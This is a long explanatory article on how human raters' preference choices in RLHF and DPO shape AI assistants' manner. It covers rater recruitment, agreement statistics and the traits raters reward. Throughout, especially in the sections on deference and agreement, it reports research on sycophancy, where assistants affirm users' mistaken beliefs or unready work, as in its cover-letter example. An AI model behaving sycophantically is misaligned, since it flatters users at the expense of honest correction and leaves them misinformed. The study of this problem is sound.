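# How the people who rate an AI assistant's answers shape its personality and deference

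## From a rater's choice to a model's manner

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models, programs that learn from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Such a model can write fluently on most subjects, but it may respond to a question with a list of more questions, because text on the web sometimes follows that pattern. Developers therefore train it further, and part of this training uses people's opinions. A person reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the one they think is best. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and this second model can grade far more answers than any staff could read. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

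Raters (companies also call them annotators or labelers) make the choices. The raters whose judgments go into one dataset or training run are its rater pool, and the records of their choices are preference data. Developers rely on choices because nobody has written down a formula for a good answer. As Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. Relying on choices also means that nobody specifies the assistant's personality, and much of it comes from what the raters choose.

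### One comparison

The procedure took its standard form in InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs of answers, which OpenAI used to train a reward model that scores any answer to predict raters' choices. Finally, the assistant answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and OpenAI trained it toward answers that scored well. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

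Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and writes that she thinks it is ready to send. In answer A, the assistant calls the letter excellent and changes one word. In answer B, it points out that the letter never mentions the job. A rater picks A. The dataset records the prompt, the two answers and the choice of A, but not the rater's reasons. Often it also omits the strength of the preference. Lambert reports that Anthropic's early interface offered raters eight grades of preference between two answers, which the developers then reduced to a win or loss for the reward model.

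To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a growing lead for A moves it toward 100%. Solving the formula for the score difference gives the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). If raters choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, the difference is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. A win rate of 73% corresponds to a difference of about 1, and 90% to about 2.2. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

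In training, the reward model's penalty on each pair is −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If it scores A 0.20 above B, the penalty is 0.60 when the rater chose A and 0.80 when the rater chose B. Over many similar pairs, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted win rate for A matches how often raters chose A. Training therefore fits the reward model to the raters' choices, and the penalty doesn't measure whether the cover letter was ready.

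### Training toward the score

The developer now adjusts the assistant to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × KL(assistant ‖ base policy).

The base policy is the model before training on preferences. For InstructGPT, it is the model trained to imitate the contractors' sample answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average, over the assistant's own answers, of ln(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y to prompt x. It is zero when the assistant gives each answer with the same probability as the base policy. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those the raters saw. Without it, the assistant could learn to produce odd text that happens to score well.

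The number β sets the price of leaving the base policy. A low price means strong optimisation pressure: training pushes the assistant further toward high-scoring answers. (Notation varies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put 1/β in the same place, so that a large β means strong pressure.) The problem has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

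where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, ideal training takes the answers the base policy could already give and reweights each by the exponential of its score. If the base policy gave A and B equally often, a β of 1 would reproduce the raters' 55 to 45, and any smaller β would exaggerate it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this solution makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Solving it for the score gives r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which would take too much computation. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and since Z(x) is the same in both, it cancels. The predicted choice between answers A and B then depends only on how much more likely the assistant is than the base policy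 to give A, compared with the same ratio for B. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on that prediction. It raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, most strongly where the assistant currently orders the two wrongly. In the paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the reinforcement-learning method. DPO is simpler to implement, but it doesn't filter out bias in the preference data, which reaches the assistant directly rather than through a separate reward model.

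### Disposition, deference and sycophancy

One comparison hardly changes a model, but thousands that lean the same way can give it a disposition, a stable tendency in how it answers, such as warmth, confidence or readiness to agree. InstructGPT had an odd tendency to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were the cause. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, so raters may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned that preference. They did not test this explanation, but it illustrates how an instruction could become a model's habit through many small choices by raters.

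Deference means giving way to the user's stated view, wish or self-assessment, whether or not this is warranted. It is warranted when an assistant has said that March has 30 days and the user objects that it has 31. Unwarranted deference is called sycophancy, as when the assistant agrees with a user that her cover letter is ready even though it never mentions the job.

Researchers define sycophancy differently. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false stance. They take prompts in which the user conveys a mistaken belief and record how often the model endorses it. This gives a clear measure, but the cover letter doesn't fit it well, because "ready to send" is not quite a factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more broadly, as affirming a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image at the expense of independent judgment or needed correction,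 even if no false statement occurs. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not qualify by themselves.

The choice of definition affects how any measurement should be read. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts omitting unwelcome caveats as sycophancy, along with matching the user's certainty when the evidence does not support it. An assistant could pass a test built from false factual claims and still do both. The wide definition has a drawback, though, because somebody must decide when agreement was warranted. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), which calls the meaning of the term contested, finds broad agreement that a model's judgment should not bend to the user's, but the verdict on praise and comfort depends on context. In practice, another rater often makes that decision. A single rate of agreement also does not identify the cause, since two models with the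 same score may fail for different reasons and need different remedies, as *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out.

### One score, many raters

The reward model's score r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who judged the answer. Suppose a hundred raters see the cover-letter pair and 55 choose A. Perhaps all hundred were wavering, and each would pick A slightly more often than not. Or perhaps 55 would pick A every time and the other 45, who have read job applications for a living, would pick B every time. A score difference of 0.20 fits both cases equally well. In the second case, the 45 raters disagree consistently rather than through random error, but the score reflects their view only as a narrower win for A. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.20 more precise.

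A developer can notice such a split only if several raters judge the same item. Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI mostly used one rater per comparison to save money. The simplest measure of agreement between raters is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters gave the same item the same verdict. For InstructGPT, it was 72.6% among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not.

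Those figures look better than they are, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that takes its name from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If raters chose each side of a pair equally often, chance alone would produce 50% disagreement, and InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.45. The correction for chance matters most when one verdict dominates. If raters mark 95% of answers harmless, two people choosing at random in that proportion would disagree only 9.5% of the time, so 90% agreement yields an alpha just below zero. Alpha can also handle missing ratings and graded scales, where a near miss can count for less than a complete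 disagreement. Neither alpha nor the raw agreement rate shows why raters disagree, since a careless rater and one who consistently dissents can lower both by the same amount.

### Where the pool enters

A developer shapes the preference data through whom it recruits, what it asks them, what it pays and checks them for, and how it combines their answers. InstructGPT illustrates each of these choices. OpenAI hired paid contractors partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers on a labelling task, so recruitment and checking narrowed the range of opinion before the first comparison. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They asked the same raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The raters' answers then went into a single reward model.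 Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group under particular instructions, and did not claim it was the right group.

### Pipelines in 2026

Later training recipes keep the outline of InstructGPT but change how answers are graded. Where a program can test an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers now reward the model for passing the test. For other answers, they often give a rubric to an AI judge, a language model that does the grading. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which an evaluator can check separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the automatic test as a rubric too, with a single criterion.

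The report on Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a pipeline with all of these parts. Its reward model learned only from human preference data, which several outside vendors supplied. The pipeline also uses AI judges, partly because the company can change a rubric at once but would have to wait for new ratings. Raters' preferences alone did not enforce the company's safety policy. In an audit, 87.8% of answers that broke the policy still received a score of 3 or more from the reward model, whose training scores ran from 1 to 5. Microsoft AI therefore gives any answer that breaks the policy the minimum reward, however well it scores otherwise. The model's manner likewise now depends on a company style guide as well as the raters' tastes, which may differ from it. The guide calls for "warmth without sycophancy" and rules out flattering introductions, and AI judges mark down answers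 that stray from it.

Human choices still shape AI models, but their influence can be indirect. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA trained an AI judge to reason about two answers and then score them, with a penalty for every departure from human ratings. Some of those ratings came from Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) team collected no new ratings and trained against an openly available reward model, along with whatever leanings it had. The Chinese developer DeepSeek moved furthest from human ratings. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it abandoned the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to check, had the model itself grade answers using rubrics, and needed only a minimal set of human annotations.

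Outsiders don't know how typical any of this is of the leading assistants. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

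## Who the raters are

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each described the people who had rated answers to train their assistants, including the raters' age, education and ethnicity. Both groups were small, and the companies had selected them in very different ways.

### Two early pools

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in four parts. They flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers on each task. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they asked this last question because they wanted a team with broad coverage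 but could not legally hire by demographic group. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement and a writing grade of 6, but its final choice was subjective.

Selecting raters who agreed with the researchers doesn't seem to have made the raters agree more with one another. The separate group, which came from the same vendors but had not taken the test, agreed among themselves more often than the training raters did.

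Only 19 of the contractors answered OpenAI's anonymous survey, so one person's answer moves a percentage by about five points. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, nearly 90% had a degree, and nobody was 65 or older. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, describes the raters as 53% based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, but those figures come from the 19 respondents' answers about ethnicity and nationality, respectively.

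OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and the raters wrote the rest. When raters judged answers to a customer's prompt, they had to guess what the customer wanted, and they could guess wrong. The customers were also an unusual group, since most came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser process for Anthropic's dataset, usually known as HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless". Anthropic invited US-based workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. The researchers looked at the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated,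 without screening them for agreement. They guessed that people who write well also judge well. These workers and some hires from Upwork formed a group of about 30 "select" workers. A larger group from Mechanical Turk mainly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful answers. The researchers later found that they agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor.

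Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts and then chose between two answers, which this report calls author-coupled rating. These raters don't have to guess what the writer wanted, but they also judge any answers that flatter them. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, with the open question of whether different people should write the prompts and rate the answers to avoid sycophancy. Separating the roles would make long conversations harder to continue, because someone else would have to choose each reply before the writer could respond.

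Anthropic published survey results for 28 select workers and 115 from the larger group. Of the 115, 94 were white, ten were Black and one was Hispanic. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, according to Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Anthropic had also tried workers from other countries, but stopped after spot checks suggested their work was of lower quality. It did not study the difference systematically.

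The number of raters overstates how many people's preferences shaped the model. If 20 workers supply 80% of the data, each supplies 4% on average, so one person's preference for cheerful answers can noticeably influence the model. Red-teaming was similarly uneven, with about 50 of the 324 participants making roughly 80% of the attacks.

### Vendors and specialists

Developers now rely more on professional raters, who, according to Lambert, produce the datasets for the most popular language models. A developer typically signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on instructions and receives the judgments in weekly batches. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with the data delivered over roughly six weeks. Raters for mathematics and programming are in such demand that developers must book them weeks ahead.

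In MultiPref, a research dataset, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers, and an expert had to hold a graduate degree in the relevant field. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to test a method for training reward models, reports 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters. The case for experts is strong for judging facts, since a chemist will catch errors in a chemistry answer that others miss. It is weaker for judging manner, because a chemistry degree gives nobody special authority on how warm an answer should be or how bluntly it should correct the user. Hiring by degree also shifts the pool further toward the highly educated, who already dominated both 2022 surveys.

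OpenAI still uses human raters on a large scale. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based partly on leaked documents, reports that the company is hiring hundreds of contractors to judge answers to real ChatGPT prompts. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several answers. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier activity, which may include where the user lives. As with InstructGPT, the raters judge answers to other people's requests, though they may now know more about the person asking. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review.

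Companies haven't always said who their raters are. *Decoding Alignment* examined how developers hire, select and prepare raters. It found detailed information for InstructGPT, but no further information for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work. Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 mentions several outside vendors, but readers can infer little about who did the rating from a vendor's involvement. Lambert calls the collection of human data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

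Who the raters are still matters when an AI judge scores the answers, because many AI judges were trained on human choices. NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, was trained partly on Arena votes, so the tastes of Arena's visitors can influence a model through that judge.

### Users who volunteer

Ordinary users rate answers too. Some products show users two replies and let them pick the better one, while others offer a thumbs up and a thumbs down. Some companies train on these ratings, and others only use them to compare models. Users judge replies to their own prompts, and the ratings come only from people who bother to give them.

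Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the largest public example. Anyone can type a prompt on the site and compare answers from two unnamed models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. The conversations covered more than 100 languages, but 77% were in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports more than 3 million votes by 2025.

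This pool is much larger than InstructGPT's 40 contractors, but its size doesn't make it representative. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. The problem is self-selection, where people choose whether to take part and those who do differ from those who don't.

A small calculation shows why more votes don't help. Let p be the share of all users who prefer a warm answer to a blunt one, and let a and b be the chances that a warm-preferring and a blunt-preferring user will vote. Then

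share of votes for the warm answer = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

If users split evenly, so p is 0.5, but those who like warmth are twice as likely to vote, the warm answer gets 67% of the votes. More votes don't correct this, because the formula doesn't include the number of voters. With 90,000 votes, the usual 95% margin of error is only about 0.3 percentage points, but it is centered on 67% instead of the true 50%. A random sample of 300 users would have a margin of nearly 6 points, but its estimate would on average be correct.

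Pollsters often correct for this by giving more weight to groups that answered too rarely. That requires knowing who answered, but Arena's public vote log contains no ages, countries or occupations. It identifies voters only by a code derived from their network address. Even with demographic data, weighting would fail if the hobbyists in each age group had different tastes from everyone else their age.

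A few enthusiasts also vote far more than the rest. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied the log from May 2023 to August 2024, which contains 491,867 voter codes. On the pairs of models they analysed, the most active 1% of codes cast 22% of the votes.

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by asking graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, to judge a sample of the same comparisons, with time to look up facts. The students agreed with Arena's voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. This is good evidence that most voters were paying attention, but it doesn't show whether they resemble the public, because Berkeley graduate students are not a representative sample of the public.

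When a rating was given matters, as well as who gave it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked at pairs of models whose versions had not changed, and found that the share of votes calling both answers bad, which averaged 17.1% over the whole period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. This was partly because people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, but the same voters also grew harsher, by 1.90 points a month. Their choices between the two models were much steadier, and the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. A thumbs down from 2023 may mean something different from one in 2024, even from the same person, while choices between two answers are probably easier to compare across years.

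### Pools built to be broader

Some researchers have tried to recruit a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues hired 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. For the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific could supply samples of at least 300 people each, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers set up 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar share. Without the quotas, Europeans and North Americans would have filled most of the places.

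Each participant first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI model. They then held up to six conversations on topics of their choice. The researchers encouraged them to spend some conversations on their values or on subjects that divide people where they live. Participants scored up to four answers to each opening prompt on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every score is linked to the rater's code and detailed profile, so other researchers can check whether, say, older participants scored answers differently. HH-RLHF's anonymous survey doesn't allow this, because it doesn't link workers' ages to their choices.

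Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in PRISM speaks English and that the pool still leans toward white, Western and educated people. Britain and America, with at least 300 places each, account for around two-fifths of it. A country needed more than one eligible Prolific worker to get its own study, which left out much of the world. Most participants (84%) had already used a language model, directly or inside another product. Even the census-matched samples were somewhat skewed, and the researchers could only partly correct this.

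Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, covers fewer countries but more languages. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report 233,319 comparisons by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They balanced the raters in each country by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 items, so researchers can see a consistent minority judgment, which InstructGPT's usual single rater per comparison would hide.

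The same paper includes a separate survey of 15,000 people, which is easy to confuse with the dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited the survey's participants to be nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and by race in the United States. The dataset was balanced on only three traits, so its raters could still include too many graduates or city dwellers. It also has no raters from Africa or East Asia.

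Careful recruitment can only do so much, because raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues found that models rarely produce answers reflecting traditional or religious values unless prompted for variety. A devout rater who would prefer such an answer will therefore rarely get to choose one.

### The pools compared

The table sets these pools side by side. A dash marks a detail without a confirmed answer.

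| Pool | Recruitment | Size | Countries | Do raters write the prompts? | Published demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test | About 40 raters | 10 nationalities among survey respondents | Mostly no | Yes, for 19 raters |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Mechanical Turk and Upwork; writing quality decided who stayed | About 30 select workers, plus a larger group | Mechanical Turk workers all in the US | Yes | Yes, for 143 raters |
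| OpenAI's ChatGPT reviewers (2026) | Contractors | Hundreds | — | No | — |
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and experts with graduate degrees | 227 raters | — | No | — |
| Chatbot Arena | Open website | About 90,000 users by January 2024 | Open to all; 77% of conversations in English | Yes | None in the public vote log |
| PRISM | Prolific; two census-matched samples and 33 national studies | 1,500 participants | Born in 75, living in 38 | Yes | Yes, linked to each rating |
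| Community Alignment | Balanced by age, gender and ethnicity; source of raters — | 233,319 comparisons; number of raters — | 5 | — | Balance on three traits |

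## Which traits raters reward

Preference data rarely includes raters' reasons, so researchers infer them from traits that are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. These traits correlate with raters' choices but may not explain them. If raters choose longer answers more often, they may like length itself or something that longer answers tend to contain. A reward model can learn to score length highly in either case.

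### Structure, length and confidence

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start from a list of 40 traits, such as "is more verbose" and "makes more confident statements". For each pair of answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decides which one shows the trait more, or that the trait doesn't separate them. The researchers then compare these labels with the human choices, using a measure they call strength:

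strength = κ × relevance.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI model picked one answer over the other. κ is Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, measures agreement beyond chance. Because the answers appear in random order, chance agreement is 50%, and κ equals 2p − 1, where p is how often the rater chose the answer with more of the trait. Ignoring tied votes, strength is therefore the share of all pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost.

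On Arena, for example, the two answers differed in structured formatting in 71% of pairs, and voters chose the more structured one in about 62% of those pairs, which gives a κ of 0.24 and a strength of 0.17. Out of every 100 pairs, the more structured answer won about 44 and lost about 27, and the answers in the other 29 did not differ in structure.

The Arena figures come from 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024. The table compares them with MultiPref and PRISM.

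| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| More polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Agrees more with the user | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Raters generally reward length, but the preference depends on the task. When Arena users wanted help with a professional email, verbosity scored −0.03 and concision 0.10. For CVs and cover letters, verbosity scored 0.16 and structure 0.22. A reward model receives the prompt as well as the answer, so it could in principle learn that people want short emails and long cover letters. Whether it does depends on how many emails are in its training data.

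In MultiPref, experts, ordinary crowdworkers and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same pairs of answers. They rewarded the same traits to different degrees. Verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert judgments, 0.37 in both samples from crowdworkers, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Structure scored 0.22 and 0.23 for experts, 0.25 and 0.26 for crowdworkers, and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers, and GPT-4 Turbo even more so, may follow simpler rules. Experts could also like the same style as everyone else but catch more errors, which can outweigh good formatting. Either way, the gap between experts and crowdworkers is modest. Replacing crowdworkers with people who have graduate degrees would weaken the preference for long, structured answers without removing it, and replacing them with GPT-4 Turbo would slightly strengthen it.

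To check the AI model's labels, one of the paper's authors labelled 100 pairs for ten traits without seeing the model's labels. Where both marked a trait as relevant, they picked the same answer 86% of the time on average. They agreed 90% of the time on verbosity and 80% on confidence, but only 61% on factual correctness, which is not far above chance. Arena's apparent reward for factual correctness (0.11) is therefore unreliable. The check also didn't cover admitting uncertainty or agreeing with the user, the two traits that matter most for deference.

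### Traits nobody listed in advance

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) identifies traits from the data instead of using a fixed list, so it can find traits that nobody thought to list. For each pair of answers, the researchers convert both into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 components, using only about four for any given pair. A language model reads pairs in which a component is strong and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model tests that description on 300 more pairs, and the researchers discard any description that fails.

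The last step relates each component to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + β × z + γ × ℓ),

where z is how strongly the component favours answer A and ℓ is the difference in word count. Since length has its own term, the researchers can estimate how much a trait changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so their results describe the more subjective conversations.

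Formatting still matters after this correction. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text raise an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowers the win rate by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. Individual raters also differed more on formatting than on any other trait.

Raters reward other traits in some datasets and penalize them in others. Flippant jokes help an answer on Arena and on Reddit, where upvotes stand in for ratings, but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on Arena, but in a comparison of 12 traits across datasets, it was the one PRISM's participants disliked most. Developers often mix such datasets for training, so the assistant may learn a compromise that suits neither group of raters.

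The largest effect on Arena is a 31-point penalty for refusing the user's request. The pairs behind this figure typically compare a correct refusal of a toxic request with an answer that complied. HH-RLHF's raters instead penalized answers that complied with violent or illegal requests, by 14 points. Giving users what they ask for is also a form of deference, and a reward model trained on the Arena votes clearly learned to favor it. The model got 8.9% of the questions right on a safety test where guessing would get 25%. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs that showed this trait most strongly, the score rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the rest of the test.

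On average, the method's components recover 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. For HH-RLHF they recover only 30%, so the list of traits leaves out most of what swayed Anthropic's raters.

### The cost of sounding unsure

Both methods suggest that raters dislike expressed uncertainty. Movva and colleagues found that answers lose 14 points in HH-RLHF when they express uncertainty or deflect instead of responding directly. Answers lose 21 points on Arena for cautious and noncommittal framing, and 10 points in PRISM for expressing uncertainty instead of answering the question.

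Raters who penalize doubt expressed "instead of answering" may have no objection to doubt itself. An assistant that responds to a clear question with "I'm not sure what you mean" has failed, so they may simply prefer the other answer. The results from *Feedback Forensics* fit this reading. *Feedback Forensics* covers admitting limits or uncertainty, which doesn't imply that the answer is missing, and the penalty is small on Arena and close to zero in MultiPref and PRISM. PRISM's participants also marked down definitive opinions by 8 points and refusals to take any view on a controversial topic by 14. They seem to have wanted an assistant that engages with the question and stays balanced.

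A reward model may not learn the distinction. If most of the uncertain answers in its training data are also unhelpful, it can fit the raters' choices by giving all uncertain answers lower scores. Movva and colleagues warn of this risk in HH-RLHF and cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that training on the dataset makes models more overconfident. The result could look a lot like sycophancy. Telling the user that her cover letter may not be ready means raising a doubt she didn't ask for, and an assistant trained to avoid expressing doubt may be more likely to leave it out. InstructGPT's hedging suggests that developers' instructions can also make a model express more uncertainty.

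### Is warmth rewarded?

*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) found that raters slightly prefer answers that sound less warm and less human-like. The paper measures human-like tone by using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" compared with "It said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. The paper measures warmth with a similar comparison between speakers such as "the friend" and "the stranger".

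Across five preference datasets, the chosen answers were on average less human-like and less warm than the rejected ones. The difference was largest in PRISM, at about 4%, and it didn't vary significantly with participants' race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. For greetings, the difference was reversed, at 3%, which could be chance. One of the five datasets, UltraFeedback, records an AI model's judgments rather than people's, but the pattern also holds in the other four.

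This seems to contradict the table above, in which a friendlier tone wins in PRISM with a strength of 0.09, but the two measures cover different parts of the answer. GPT-2 scored only the first 300 characters, where phrases like "Happy to help!" usually appear, while Gemini assessed the whole answer. PRISM's participants also liked longer answers, which had more room to sound friendly, and *Feedback Forensics* doesn't correct for length. Participants favoured polite (0.15) and formal (0.17) language and disfavoured casual language (−0.05), so they may have liked good manners but not chumminess.

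Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to sound less human and asked people to compare its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The less human-like answers won 40% of the comparisons and the original answers 36%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Some people liked the original's friendliness. Others found it wordy or insincere, and one objected to "the AI implying that it's sorry" when it has no feelings. On this evidence, raters' choices don't explain why assistants are so effusive. The cause could instead be a developer's sample answers or style guide.

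### Does agreement win?

The standard evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they labelled the answers in HH-RLHF for various features and used a Bayesian regression to estimate how each feature affected which answer raters chose, with the others held fixed. Raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. But users are often right, and a single estimate averages over cases where agreement was warranted and cases where it wasn't.

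Myra Cheng, the first author of *HUMT DUMT*, also led two studies of sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2026) measures social sycophancy, the excessive validation of how users want to see themselves. In four preference datasets, the chosen answers showed slightly more of it than the rejected ones. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) looks at advice about personal conflicts. AI models endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. Users could also prefer and trust the flattering advice, which is the more worrying finding for products that learn from their own users' ratings.

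*Feedback Forensics* reports low strengths for agreement (0.04, 0.00 and 0.01), but strength is low for any trait that rarely separates two answers. On Arena, the answers differed in how far they agreed with the user in only 11% of pairs. In those pairs the more agreeable answer won about 65% of the time, a bigger advantage than structured formatting had. Only 5% of Arena pairs differed in agreeing with the user "even if factually incorrect", and the answer that did so more also won about 65% of the time. In MultiPref, that answer lost about two-thirds of the time, although only 2% of pairs differed on this trait.

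### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study from October 2026, examines whether agreement with the user was warranted, which a simple count of agreement doesn't show. It covers AI judges' rubrics, personalisation, and preference data from HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim.

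An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first labels the claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or a matter of values or religion. It then scores each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit validation). The study's main measure is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. Like strength, it is a difference in percentage points.

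| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

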